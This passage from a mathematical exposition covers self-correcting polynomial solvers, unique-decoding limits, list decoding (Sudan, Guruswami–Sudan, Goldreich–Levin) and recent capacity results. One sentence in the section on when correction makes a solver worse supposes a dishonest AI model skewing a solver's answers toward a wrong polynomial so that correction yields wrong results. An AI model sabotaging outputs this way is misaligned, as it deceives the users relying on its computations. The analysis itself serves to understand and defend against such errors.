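| 3/4 + 1/poly(n) | Berlekamp–Welch | Line | Gemmell and colleagues |
| 1/2 + 1/poly(n) | Berlekamp–Welch | Curve | Gemmell and Sudan |
| 1/poly(n) | List decoding | Curve | Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar |

Here 1/poly(n) means one divided by some polynomial in n. The term appears in the second and third rows because the number of queries grows as a power of 1/δ. The corrector stays efficient if δ shrinks like 1/n or 1/n², but not if δ shrinks exponentially.

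The second row shows that, over a sufficiently large field, computing the permanent correctly on 76% of matrices is as hard as computing it on all of them, which covers the 90% success rate that Lipton's result left open. The third row lowers the figure to 51%. Aaronson and Arkhipov combine all four rows in one theorem. For any success rate α of at least 1/poly(n) and any prime above (3n/α)², computing the permanent of a random matrix with probability α is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. The success rate in the fourth row can be below one half because list decoding allows several candidate polynomials instead of one.

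These results depend on the finite field, where x + tY is uniformly random for every nonzero t. Over the complex numbers, with Gaussian entries, the points near t = 0 are close to x and do not look like random matrices. Aaronson and Arkhipov instead query the solver at (1 − t)Y + tX for very small t, where the matrix is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian one, and extrapolate to t = 1. This gives the 3/4 threshold for exact permanents of Gaussian matrices. They conjecture that the two lower thresholds also hold in this setting.

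## Why can no corrector guarantee a single answer past half the distance?

The curve corrector works at error rates up to almost half the distance. No other choice of queries or better decoder can guarantee a single answer past half the distance, because two different polynomials can then fit the solver's answers equally well.

### One solver for two polynomials

For any polynomial P of degree at most d, the polynomial Q = P + 1 differs from P on every input. Suppose a solver returns the value of P on half the inputs and the value of Q on the other half (if the number of inputs is odd, one half has an extra input). The solver is wrong on half the inputs whether the correct function is P or Q, and its answers are the same in both cases.

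A corrector for this error rate would have to return P(x) in the first case and Q(x) = P(x) + 1 in the second, each with probability above one half. But its output depends only on x, its own coin flips and the solver's answers, and none of these differ between the two cases. It would therefore have to return each value with probability above one half in both cases, which is impossible because the probabilities of two different outputs add up to at most 1.

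The proof holds for any amount of computing power and any number of queries. Even a corrector that read the solver's entire table could do no better than choose between P(x) and Q(x) at random, and a majority vote over many runs would not help. If the table agrees with each of k polynomials P, P + 1, …, P + k − 1 on a fraction 1/k of the inputs, every input has k possible correct values, and the corrector's chance of being right is at most 1/k for at least one of the polynomials.

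The proof assumes that the corrector uses no information about the function except that it is a polynomial of degree at most d. Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan stress in *Learning Polynomials with Queries* that self-correction past an error rate of one half fails whenever the class contains more than one function. A corrector built for the permanent has only one candidate, and with unlimited computing power it could compute the permanent without the solver. This is why the result of Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar, which needs a success rate of only 1/poly(n), does not contradict the proof.

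### The exact limit

P and P + 1 never agree, so they give a barrier at one half. Two polynomials that sometimes agree give a lower one, because the solver's answers on the shared inputs fit both. Let u be the first variable, choose d different field elements a₁, …, a_d, and let

Q = P + (u − a₁)(u − a₂)⋯(u − a_d).

The product has degree d and is zero exactly when u is one of the chosen elements. So P and Q agree on a fraction d/q of the inputs, the most that two different polynomials of degree d can share. The solver returns the common value on those inputs and divides the rest equally between P and Q. Whichever polynomial is correct, its error rate is

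(1 − d/q)/2.

The same argument about probabilities applies at every input where P and Q differ, which is 99% of inputs when d = 100 and q = 10,007.

Below this limit, at most one polynomial of degree d can be correct, so the limit is exact. The curve corrector comes close to it over large fields but leaves more room for improvement over small ones. For polynomials of degree 10 modulo 101, the limit is 45%, but Chebyshev's inequality only guarantees that the curve corrector works up to about 33%.

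The same reasoning applies to every class of functions. If two functions disagree on a fraction D of inputs, a solver can match each function on half of those inputs and both functions everywhere else, giving it an error rate of D/2 for both. Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan (2018) state in *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids* that a class with a corrector for error rate δ must have distance at least 2δ. Since no distance is larger than 1, no corrector for a class with more than one function can tolerate an error rate above one half.

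### Two lists modulo 7

The example used for Berlekamp–Welch decoding shows the ambiguity. The correct polynomial is again 2x + 3 modulo 7, queried at x = 1, …, 6, and the decoder can correct at most two wrong answers.

Suppose the answers are 5, 0, 2, 5, 0, 2. The table compares them with two lines.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Matches | Value at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | | |
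| 2x + 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2x + 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each line matches three answers, and no other line matches more than two. So the value at 0 is 3 or 4, and the list gives no reason to prefer either. Berlekamp–Welch decoding reports failure because no line matches four answers.

Now suppose only the third answer changes, from 2 to 3, so the answers are 5, 0, 3, 5, 0, 2. The correct line now matches only the first two answers, while 2x + 4 matches the other four. The decoder therefore returns 4 as the value at 0, without reporting an error. A solver for 2x + 4 that was wrong at x = 1 and x = 2 could give the same list, and then 4 would be the right result.

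### When correction makes a solver worse

The same thing can happen over the whole input space. Let P be the correct polynomial, with d = 100 and q = 10,007. Suppose the solver returns the values of a wrong polynomial Q on 55% of inputs and P's values on the remaining 45%. Its error rate is about 55% measured against P but at most 45% measured against Q, which is within the curve corrector's tolerance. A single random curve with 10,006 query points therefore returns Q(x) with probability at least 98%, and a majority vote over several curves makes that result almost certain.

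P and Q agree on at most 1% of inputs, so correction raises the error rate from about 55% to at least 99%. If the solver matched P on 55% of inputs and Q on 45%, correction would remove every error. Near one half, a small change in the solver can turn a corrected version that is right everywhere into one that is wrong almost everywhere. A saboteur or a dishonest AI model therefore only has to make the solver follow one wrong polynomial on slightly more than half of the inputs.

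A user can get a warning by accepting a lower tolerance. Suppose the user accepts the corrected function only if it matches the solver on at least 80% of inputs, which the user can estimate from a random sample. In the example, the corrected function, Q, matches on only about 55%, so the user rejects it. More generally, if a wrong polynomial matches the solver on 80% of inputs, the correct one can match on at most the other 20% plus the 1% where the two polynomials agree. A wrong polynomial can therefore pass the check only if the solver's error rate is at least 79%. However, the user also rejects correct results whenever the error rate is between 20% and 49%.

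### Why random wrong answers do less harm

In all these examples the wrong answers agree with each other because they all lie on one polynomial. If the wrong answers have random values instead, the correct function can be identified even when the solver is usually wrong.

The simplest case is a constant function modulo 101. If 90% of the answers are wrong and their values are random, each wrong value makes up about 0.9% of the answers, so the right value, at 10%, is still the most common.

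Voting for the most common output can also recover a linear function at an error rate far above the worst-case limit. Suppose a solver for a linear function of several variables modulo 10,007 gives random values on 90% of inputs. The two-call corrector then gets two right answers in only 1% of runs, and in the rest its output is practically a random number between 0 and 10,006. Over 1,000 runs, f(x) appears about ten times and no other value is likely to appear more than three times, so the vote will probably pick f(x).

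Goldreich and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. An adversary chooses the inputs on which the solver is right, and the solver's values everywhere else are uniformly random. If the solver agrees with the correct polynomial on at least a 2(d + 1)/q fraction of inputs and there are enough variables, then almost certainly no other polynomial of degree d agrees with the solver on even half as many. With d = 100 and q = 10,007, this threshold is about 2%. Another polynomial agrees with the correct one on at most a d/q fraction of inputs and matches about one in q of the random values, so it rarely agrees with the solver on much more than a (d + 1)/q fraction. The proof adds up the chances of an exception over all polynomials of degree d. The solver's answers therefore almost certainly determine the correct polynomial, but finding it efficiently is a separate problem.

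In this theorem, the adversary chooses which inputs get wrong answers, and only the values of those answers are random. Randomizing the positions but not the values would not be enough. If each input independently had a 55% chance of being wrong, and every wrong answer came from Q, the solver would agree with Q on about 55% of inputs and the corrector would still return Q.

### Mixtures of random and adversarial errors

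Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors*, work out how the two kinds of error combine on a list of m points. Suppose an adversary sets a of the answers and another r answers are random. The correct polynomial then matches m − a − r points. A competing polynomial can match about d of the right answers and all a of the adversary's, but it has few matches among the random ones if the field is large. The correct polynomial has more matches when m − a − r > d + a, or

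2a + r < m − d.

An adversarial error therefore counts twice, because it removes a match from the correct polynomial and adds one to a competitor. A random error only removes a match. If all errors are adversarial, the condition becomes 2e < m − d, which is the condition for Berlekamp–Welch decoding. Brakensiek and colleagues prove that unique decoding is impossible in the worst case when the condition fails, and that when it holds with a small margin, the correct polynomial is almost certainly the only one that fits.

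With 1,000 points and d = 100, the sum 2a + r can be at most 899. If all the errors are adversarial, the answer may become ambiguous once there are more than 449. If the adversary sets 100 answers, there can be almost 700 random errors too, making nearly 80% of the answers wrong. If all the errors are random, the total can approach 90%. Kumar and Ron-Zewi write that codes can tolerate roughly twice as many random errors as adversarial ones.

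Berlekamp–Welch decoding does not benefit from this, because its limit is the same for both kinds of error. Bleichenbacher, Kiayias and Yung found a way to extend it when the solver returns s values at every point, each from a different polynomial of degree at most d, and an error replaces all s values at once. The s polynomials then share one error locator E, while each has its own product N. For e errors there are e unknown coefficients in E and e + d + 1 in each N, and each point gives s equations. The equations are at least as numerous as the unknowns when

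sm ≥ e + s(e + d + 1), or equivalently e ≤ (s/(s + 1))(m − d − 1).

For s = 1 this is the usual limit. For s = 4, with 1,000 points and d = 100, the limit rises from 449 errors to 719. An adversary can choose values that make some of the equations redundant, so having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. For random values, Bleichenbacher and colleagues proved that the method succeeds with high probability. Brakensiek and colleagues extended this result to mixtures of random and adversarial errors.

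### Random errors in yes-or-no problems

A solver for a yes-or-no problem has only one possible wrong answer to each question, so if a random half of its answers are wrong, its answers are no more informative than coin flips. The highest error rate any method can tolerate is therefore just below one half.

Nareddy and Mishra (2025) show how to reach this level for many NP-complete problems in *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, later retitled *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers*. In their model, a random subset of the solver's answers is wrong, and the procedure must be right on every input for all but a tiny fraction of the possible subsets. For any ε > 0, their deterministic methods tolerate an error rate of 0.5 − ε in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. The problems include Boolean satisfiability (whether some assignment makes a logical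 formula true), graph coloring, and finding a Hamiltonian cycle (a cycle that visits every vertex of a graph once).

Their methods use symmetry instead of polynomials. For example, the clique problem asks whether a graph with n vertices contains k vertices that are all connected to each other. Renaming the vertices usually produces a different input, but never changes the answer. There are two cases:

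- If the graph has many different renamed copies, on the order of n³ or more, the method queries the solver on many of them and takes the majority. At an error rate of 49%, at least 50.5% of the answers are then right, except with very small probability.
- If it has fewer copies, the graph must be highly symmetric, because the number of different copies times the number of symmetries is always n!. Most of the possible cliques are then equivalent to each other. The method checks one from each group directly, without using the solver.

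If the result extended to an error rate of exactly one half, coin flips could replace the solver, and every problem in NP would have an efficient randomized algorithm.

The new result depends on the errors being in random positions. Nareddy and Mishra cite a theorem of Bogdanov and Trevisan that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no efficient one-pass corrector for an NP-complete problem can handle adversarial errors, even at a rate of 1/poly(n). The new result doesn't show that NP-complete problems are hard on average. A random graph almost never contains a clique of n/2 vertices, so a program that always answers "no" is right on nearly every input, but its errors are not randomly placed.

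Renaming also fails for functions with too little symmetry. For the product of two large primes, the only other input with the same answer is the same two primes in reverse order. At an error rate of 49%, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong, so a majority vote doesn't help. Multiplication modulo R does have the four-call corrector, but that relies on linearity. Nareddy and Mishra conjecture that every NP-complete problem has enough symmetry for their approach.

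### Lower limits on bit strings

The limit for low-degree polynomials is close to one half only because their distance over a large field is close to 1. The limit drops if the inputs are restricted to strings of n bits, even if the polynomial's values can still be arbitrary numbers.

On bit strings, the product x₁x₂⋯x_d is zero unless x₁ through x_d are all 1, which happens on a fraction 2^(−d) of inputs. Two polynomials that differ by this product disagree only on those inputs, and no two different polynomials of degree d disagree on a smaller fraction. So the distance is 2^(−d), and the limit is half that, 2^(−d−1).

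A solver can be equally close to two different polynomials. Let Q = P + x₁x₂⋯x_d, and let the solver return P + x₁x₂⋯x_{d+1}. If P is correct, the solver is wrong when the first d + 1 bits are all 1. If Q is correct, it is wrong when the first d bits are 1 and the next is 0. In both cases, it is wrong on a fraction 2^(−d−1) of inputs.

| Degree | Inputs | Distance | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All lists of numbers modulo 10,007 | 99.99% | Just under 50% |
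| 100 | All lists of numbers modulo 10,007 | 99% | 49.5% |
| 1 | Bit strings | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | Bit strings | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | Bit strings | About 0.1% | About 0.05% |

Reaching the limit is also harder on bit strings. The line corrector does not apply, because points on a line through a bit string usually have coordinates other than 0 and 1. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) still gives a corrector for linear functions that tolerates any error rate below 1/4. It makes about log n queries, up to factors of log log n. The functions can take values in any Abelian group (a set with an addition like that of the integers), so the result also covers real-valued functions.

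The dependence on n comes from the need for random-looking queries. Write the bits as −1 and +1, and suppose the corrector must compute the value of a real-valued linear function with no constant term at the all-ones string. It takes a weighted sum of the solver's answers. For this to be right for every such function, the same weighted sum of the query strings must equal the all-ones string. The entries of the all-ones string add up to n, but a random string has about as many entries of −1 as +1, so its entries add up to only about √n in absolute value. The absolute values of the weights must therefore add up to at least the order of √n. Bafna and colleagues show that with k queries the weights need not exceed roughly k^k. So k · k^k must be at least on the order of √n, which requires k to be at least on the order of log n / log log n.

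Amireddy and colleagues almost match this lower bound. They construct about log n strings, each with entries that add up to 1 or −1, whose weighted sum is the all-ones string. All the answers have to be right, so this step works only when the error rate is below about 1/log n. Two earlier stages bring the error rate down from just under 1/4, much as the first stage of the two-stage corrector did for polynomials over a field.

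The same researchers extend the method to higher degrees in *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (2024). For each fixed degree d, their corrector tolerates any error rate below 2^(−d−1) with about (log n)^d queries. They leave open whether about log n queries are enough when d > 1. When the values are taken modulo a fixed number, the number of queries does not depend on n.

Both papers also show that only a limited number of polynomials remain possible between half the distance and the full distance. For error rates up to 2^(−d) − ε, the number of candidates depends on d and ε but not on n. For linear functions, this range extends to just below 50%, although the general bound based on distance alone guarantees a short list only up to about 29%. At the full distance the list can become infinite, because a solver that always returns 0 disagrees with c·x₁x₂⋯x_d on only a 2^(−d)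 fraction of inputs for every nonzero real c.

### The Goldreich–Levin theorem

The best-known example of a short list past the limit concerns *parities*, the linear functions on bit strings with yes-or-no values. Each of the 2ⁿ parities on n-bit strings adds up a fixed subset of the input bits modulo 2. Their limit is again 1/4. A solver that returns 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 is already ambiguous at that error rate, because it matches three parities on three quarters of inputs: x₁, x₂ and the parity of the empty subset, which is always 0.

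In 1989, Goldreich and Levin proved that the list of possible parities stays short almost up to an error rate of 1/2, and gave an algorithm that finds it. For any solver and any ε > 0, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε and, with high probability, lists every parity that matches the solver on at least a 1/2 + ε fraction of inputs.

The length of the list follows from a short calculation. Write all yes-or-no values as +1 and −1, and define a parity's correlation with the solver as the average product of their values. This equals 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the agreement. The parities are orthogonal to each other and there are as many of them as there are inputs, so the squares of the 2ⁿ correlations add up to exactly 1. A parity with agreement of at least 1/2 + ε has a squared correlation of at least 4ε². The number of such parities is therefore at most

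1/(4ε²).

This bound gives at most 4 candidates at an error rate of 25%, 25 candidates at 40% and 2,500 candidates at 49%, however long the input strings are. Goldreich and colleagues generalize the algorithm and the bound to linear functions over a field of size q. At most (1 − 1/q)²/ε² of these functions can have an agreement of 1/q + ε or more.

The algorithm has to choose its own queries. If it had only the solver's answers on random inputs, finding the parity would mean learning parity with noise, a problem researchers generally believe to be hard even when the errors are random.

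Goldreich and Levin wanted the theorem for cryptography. A *one-way function* g is easy to compute but hard to invert. They asked how well an efficient program, given g(s) and a random string x, could predict the parity of the bits of s that x selects. For a fixed s, a program that is right on a 1/2 + ε fraction of strings x computes one particular parity function with some errors, so the theorem's list of candidates includes s. Computing g for every candidate shows which ones map to g(s), so the program could be used to invert g. Therefore, if g is one-way, no efficient program can predict the parity noticeably better than a coin flip.

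At an error rate of exactly 1/2, the list can no longer be short. A solver that always answers 0 matches every parity on at least half the inputs, so all 2ⁿ parities remain candidates.

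## How does list decoding find every candidate past the limit?

The Goldreich–Levin theorem has a counterpart for polynomials of higher degree. *List decoding*, which Elias and Wozencraft introduced independently in the late 1950s, returns a list of polynomials instead of a single one. Given the solver's answers and a fraction ρ, a list decoder returns every polynomial of degree at most d that matches at least that fraction of the answers. If the solver is right that often, the correct polynomial is one of these *candidates*.

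List decoding is useful only if the list is short and the decoder can find it without trying every polynomial. The bound on the list's length holds for any number of variables. The algorithms work on polynomials in one variable, which is what a corrector gets along a line or curve. Local list decoding extends them to functions of many variables.

### Why the list is short

Suppose k different polynomials each match the solver on at least a fraction ρ of inputs. Adding up their matches gives at least kρ, but this counts an input several times if several candidates match there. Two candidates can both match the solver only where they agree with each other, which is on at most a d/q fraction of inputs. Subtracting this overlap for each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs removes at least all of the double counting. What remains cannot exceed the whole input space, so

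kρ − k(k − 1)d/(2q) ≤ 1.

For k = 2, this gives ρ ≤ (1 + d/q)/2, which is the unique-decoding limit again. For k = 3, it gives ρ ≤ 1/3 + d/q, so with d = 100 and q = 10,007 there are at most two candidates up to an error rate of about 65%. The same calculation gives at most three candidates up to about 73%.

In general, there are at most 2/ρ candidates as long as ρ ≥ √(2d/q). Suppose there were more, and let k be the smallest whole number above 2/ρ. Then k − 1 ≤ 2/ρ and d/q ≤ ρ²/2, so the subtracted term is at most kρ/2. The left side is then at least kρ/2, which is more than 1, a contradiction. The bound is within a factor of two of the best possible, because a solver can divide the inputs equally among 1/ρ polynomials P, P + 1, P + 2 and so on.

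Kumar and Ron-Zewi give a sharper count. Let L be the number of candidates, and count how many of them match the solver at a random input. The average is at least Lρ. For a given average, the number of matching pairs is smallest when the count is the same at every input, so there are at least Lρ(Lρ − 1)/2 matching pairs on average. There are also at most d/q times L(L − 1)/2, since each pair agrees on at most a d/q fraction of inputs. Comparing the two gives

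L ≤ (ρ − d/q)/(ρ² − d/q) whenever ρ² > d/q.

The error rate at which the denominator reaches zero, 1 − √(d/q), is the *Johnson bound*. The proof uses only how often two polynomials can agree, so it works for any class of functions. For a class with distance δ, the Johnson bound is 1 − √(1 − δ), which lies between δ/2 and δ. For linear functions on bit strings, where δ = 1/2, this gives the 29% mentioned earlier.

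With d = 100 and q = 10,007, the Johnson bound is 90%, compared with 49.5% for unique decoding. The formula gives a maximum of 6 candidates at an error rate of 80%, 47 at 89% and 437 at 89.9%.

### Sudan's algorithm

Even when the list of candidates is short, it can be hard to find. In 1997, Sudan gave an efficient algorithm that works past the unique-decoding limit when the degree is low. The input is again m points xᵢ with values yᵢ. The Berlekamp–Welch curve N(x) − yE(x) = 0 is linear in y, so it can contain the graph of only one polynomial. Sudan allowed higher powers of y so that the curve can contain several graphs.

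Define the weight of a term xᵃyᵇ as a + db. This is the highest degree the term can have after we replace y by a polynomial of degree d. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the smallest W for which more than m different terms have weight at most W.
2. Using only these terms, find a nonzero polynomial Q(x, y) with Q(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 0 at all m points.
3. Factor Q, and collect every factor of the form y − p(x) where p has degree at most d.
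4. Keep the polynomials p that match enough of the values.

Step 2 always succeeds because each point gives one linear equation in the coefficients of Q, with zero constant term, and a system of such equations has a nonzero solution whenever it has more unknowns than equations.

Let p be any polynomial of degree at most d that matches more than W of the values. Substituting p(x) for y turns Q into a polynomial in x alone, Q(x, p(x)), of degree at most W. At every point where p matches the data, Q(xᵢ, p(xᵢ)) = Q(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 0, so this polynomial has more than W roots and must be zero everywhere. Dividing Q by y − p(x), with y as the variable, leaves the remainder Q(x, p(x)), which is zero. So y − p(x) is a factor of Q for every such p, and step 3 finds them all. The number of candidates cannot exceed the highest power of y in Q.

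About W²/(2d) terms have weight at most W. Setting this count equal to m gives W ≈ √(2dm), so the algorithm needs about √(2dm) right values. Randomized methods from the 1980s can do the factoring in polynomial time. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent deterministic version of list decoding by Chatterjee, Harsha and Kumar.

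The ambiguous list modulo 7, with the answers 5, 0, 2, 5, 0, 2 at x = 1, …, 6, shows the method at work. For d = 1, six terms have weight at most 2: 1, x, y, x², xy and y². Six equations in six unknowns need not have a nonzero solution, but here they do:

Q(x, y) = y² + 3xy + 4x² + 5.

At the first point, for example, Q(1, 5) = 25 + 15 + 4 + 5 = 49, which is 0 modulo 7. Q factors into (y − 2x − 3)(y − 2x − 4), so the decoder returns both lines that match three answers.

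A larger example has 1,000 points and degree 20, as for the 10 × 10 permanent on a random curve. Berlekamp–Welch decoding needs 511 right values here. The estimate for Sudan's algorithm is √(2 × 20 × 1,000) = 200, but 191 are enough, because with W = 190, Q can have 1,010 terms. Q then contains no power of y above the ninth.

Kumar and Ron-Zewi calculate that Sudan's algorithm tolerates more errors than Berlekamp–Welch only when the degree is below about 17% of the number of points.

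### Multiple zeros

Guruswami and Sudan removed this restriction in 1999 by making Q vanish several times at each data point. A polynomial Q(x, y) has a zero of multiplicity r at (xᵢ, yᵢ) if the expansion of Q(xᵢ + T, yᵢ + U) in powers of T and U has no terms of total degree below r. Each point now gives r(r + 1)/2 equations, one for each coefficient that must be zero.

In return, each match counts r times. If p(xᵢ) = yᵢ, then p(xᵢ + T) differs from yᵢ by a multiple of T, so every remaining term is divisible by Tʳ. Q(x, p(x)) is therefore divisible by (x − xᵢ)ʳ. With t matches, it has at least rt roots, counted with multiplicity, so it is identically zero once rt exceeds W.

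Going from r = 1 to r = 2 shows why the trade is worth making. The number of equations triples, but the number of terms in Q grows with the square of W, so W only has to grow by a factor of √3. Each match now counts twice, so the number of matches needed falls by a factor of √3/2, or about 13%. For general r, the algorithm needs roughly

√(dm(1 + 1/r))

right values, which approaches √(dm) as r grows. As a fraction of the m points, this is √(d/m), the Johnson bound. It is lower than the (m + d)/2 of Berlekamp–Welch decoding for every degree below m.

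The table gives exact counts for 1,000 points and degree 20. The last column gives the highest power of y in the polynomial, which limits the number of candidates.

| Method | Multiplicity r | Equations | Right values needed | Most candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlekamp–Welch | 1 | 1,000 | 511 | 1 |
| Sudan | 1 | 1,000 | 191 | 9 |
| Guruswami–Sudan | 2 | 3,000 | 169 | 16 |
| Guruswami–Sudan | 3 | 6,000 | 161 | 24 |
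| Guruswami–Sudan | 10 | 55,000 | 148 | 73 |
| Guruswami–Sudan | 105 | 5,565,000 | 142 | 745 |

Since √(20 × 1,000) is about 141.4, no multiplicity brings the requirement below 142 right values. Small multiplicities achieve most of the reduction, and lowering the requirement by the last six values takes about a hundred times as many equations.

Suppose a solver is right on only 20% of 10 × 10 matrices. Among 1,000 queries on a random curve, an average of 200 answers are right, with a variance of 160. With r = 10, decoding fails only if the number of right answers is at least 53 below average, which by Chebyshev's inequality has probability at most 160/53², or about 5.7%. At least 94% of curves therefore give a list of at most 73 polynomials that includes the correct one. The corrector then needs a way to choose which polynomial to evaluate at t = 0. A majority vote over many curves may not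 help, because a wrong polynomial that also agrees with the solver on 20% of matrices would appear on nearly every list.

### Very long lists past the Johnson bound

No decoder can go down to d + 1 matches, because there can be too many candidates to list. Any d + 1 of the values determine a polynomial of degree at most d, so 1,000 random answers can have on the order of 10⁴³ candidates of degree 20 with 21 matches each. The *list-decoding capacity* is the error rate 1 − d/m, at which about d of the values are right. Some lists of answers have exponentially many candidates above that rate, but below it the number could in principle be small, as it is for random codes over large alphabets. The capacity describes very long lists of answers, and shorter ones can have many candidates even below it. For 1,000 random answers in a field of size 1,009, the expected number of degree-20 candidates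 with 40 matches is still more than 100 trillion.

For 1,000 points and degree 20, the Johnson bound is an error rate of about 86% and the capacity is 98%. Whether list decoding works between the two depends on the field.

Over a field with n = 2ᵏ elements, the list can be long as soon as agreement reaches the Johnson bound. Suppose the solver returns x^(n/2) for every element x of the field. Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami (2026) explain in *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* that the field is also a vector space over the two-element field, and that it has n − 1 subspaces containing exactly half of its elements. For each of these subspaces, the polynomial whose roots are its elements is x^(n/2) plus terms of degree at most n/4. So on each subspace, x^(n/2) agrees with a polynomial of degree at most n/4. With 256 elements, for example, x¹²⁸ agrees with 255 different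 polynomials of degree at most 64 on 128 elements each, which is half the field and exactly the Johnson bound for this degree.

Smaller subspaces give much longer lists. The polynomial whose roots form a subspace has only terms in x, x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on, so it has few coefficients. There are far more subspaces than combinations of leading coefficients, so many of these polynomials share the same leading terms. A solver that returns the value of those leading terms agrees with a different low-degree polynomial on each of the corresponding subspaces.

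Ben-Sasson, Kopparty and Radhakrishnan used this idea in 2010 to construct lists longer than any polynomial in n, but only when the degree is a vanishing share of the field size. Alrabiah and colleagues extended the result to degrees that are a fixed share of the field size. For fields whose size is a power of 16, and degrees of about a quarter of the field size, they found lists whose length grows like n raised to a multiple of log n. The error rate exceeds the Johnson bound by an amount that shrinks to zero as the field grows. In these cases no algorithm can list all the candidates in polynomial time, because there are too many to write down.

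### Prime fields

For arithmetic modulo any sufficiently large prime, however, Brakensiek and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm in September 2026 that list-decodes up to any fixed margin below capacity. It works for every choice of points, if the degree is a fixed share of the number of points. Their first version covered only low degrees, and a reduction by Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami extended it to the rest.

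The work grew out of a crowd-sourced effort to win a prize backed by the Ethereum Foundation. One submission proved a short-list guarantee for a particular set of 262,144 points, at a radius of 76,790 errors. This is only about ten errors past the Johnson bound, but Brakensiek and colleagues knew of no earlier guarantee past the bound for a specific set of points. They generalized the submission's technique with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model from OpenAI.

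The improvement comes from a weakness in the Guruswami–Sudan equations. These make Q vanish for every possible deviation U from yᵢ, although the only deviations that matter are those of a polynomial passing through the data point. Brakensiek and colleagues let Q depend on the derivatives of p as well as on p itself. The decoder doesn't know the derivatives, but at a point where p(xᵢ) = yᵢ they must satisfy

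p(xᵢ + T) = yᵢ + T·p₁(xᵢ + T) − T²·p₂(xᵢ + T) + …,

where pⱼ is the j-th derivative divided by j!. This is a Taylor expansion taken backwards, from xᵢ + T to xᵢ. After s derivatives, the error is divisible by T^(s+1).

The algorithm keeps the derivatives as unknown symbols and uses the relation to replace p. The remaining error term already contains s + 1 factors of T, so ensuring a zero of high multiplicity takes only about 1/(s + 1) as many equations. The substitution also creates new combinations of derivatives, and each needs its own equations. Limiting Q to a carefully chosen set of terms keeps the number of equations added below the number saved. Every polynomial with enough matches then satisfies a differential equation given by Q, and an algorithm that Kopparty published in 2015 lists all the solutions.

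*Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) works out the case of a single derivative. For very low degrees, using one derivative reduces the number of matches required from √(dm) to nearly √(dm/2). At 1,000 points and degree 20, however, the paper's estimate is about 164 matches, more than the 142 that Guruswami–Sudan requires. By the same estimate, one derivative helps only if the degree is below about 0.45% of the number of points.

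Getting close to capacity requires a very large number of derivatives. If the degree is 2% of the number of points and the target is twice as many matches as the degree, Harsha and colleagues' formula gives more than 500 million. The running time is still polynomial, because the number of derivatives does not depend on the number of points, but the exponent is far too large for practical use. Their version requires the field's characteristic to exceed the degree. The characteristic is q for arithmetic modulo a prime q, but 2 for the fields in the counterexamples, so the counterexamples do not contradict their result.

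Jeronimo showed in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes* (2026) that the length of the list is at most a power of the number of points, whatever the size of the field. Alrabiah and colleagues disproved a conjecture that the length does not grow with the number of points over prime fields. For infinitely many primes p, they constructed a solver that agrees with at least p different polynomials of degree below (p + 1)/3 on (p − 1)/2 inputs each. Its error rate is about 50%, well below the capacity of about 67%.

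### Special points and richer answers

Before these results, researchers had reached capacity by choosing the points or by changing what each answer contains. A series of papers showed that for randomly chosen points, with high probability, the list at a margin ε below capacity has on the order of 1/ε candidates, even if the field is only a constant factor larger than the number of points. These papers did not give an efficient algorithm for finding the list.

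In their March 2026 survey, Kumar and Ron-Zewi call finding explicit points with this property, together with an efficient decoder, a major open problem. It has since been largely solved. Any points work modulo a large enough prime if the list can be of polynomial length. In *Deterministic Constructions of Reed–Solomon Codes Beyond the Johnson Bound*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe a construction by Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami that reaches capacity with a deterministic decoder and lists within a constant factor of the optimal length. It needs larger fields than random points do, because its field size is a power of the number of points, with an exponent that depends on the margin below capacity. Chatterjee and colleagues' own construction also gets past the Johnson bound, but it is slower and covers only low degrees.

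Efficient decoding is easier when each answer contains more information about p. In a *multiplicity code*, each answer contains the value of p and its first few derivatives at a point. In a *folded* Reed–Solomon code, each answer contains the values of p at several related points. An error may change everything in one answer, but a right answer gives the decoder several values. In 2008, Guruswami and Rudra published an efficient decoder for folded codes that works up to capacity, the first for any explicit code.

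The simplest decoder for multiplicity codes, which Kumar and Ron-Zewi present, uses a polynomial Q that is linear in the value and the derivatives. If each answer contains s numbers, Q has s + 1 parts whose coefficients the decoder can choose, but there is still only one equation per point. The number of right answers needed is

(m + sd + 1)/(s + 1), rounded up.

For 1,000 points and degree 20, the method needs agreement at 511 points with values only, 184 with four derivatives and 110 with nine. The requirement of 110 is below the Johnson bound of 142 for plain values.

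### What a self-corrector can use

The function being corrected determines the degree, and often the field, so a self-corrector can't choose its code the way the designer of a communication system can. Multiplicity codes are usually ruled out because they also need derivatives, and solvers usually return only the function's values.

The permanent is a partial exception because its derivative with respect to one entry is the permanent of the matrix without that entry's row and column, which a solver for smaller matrices could compute. But the derivative along a line or curve combines up to n² of these permanents, and a single error in them can make it wrong.

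Folding runs into a similar problem. A corrector can put the solver's answers into groups itself, but a group is right only if every answer in it is. If a solver is right on a random 20% of inputs, a group of five answers is right only about 0.03% of the time.

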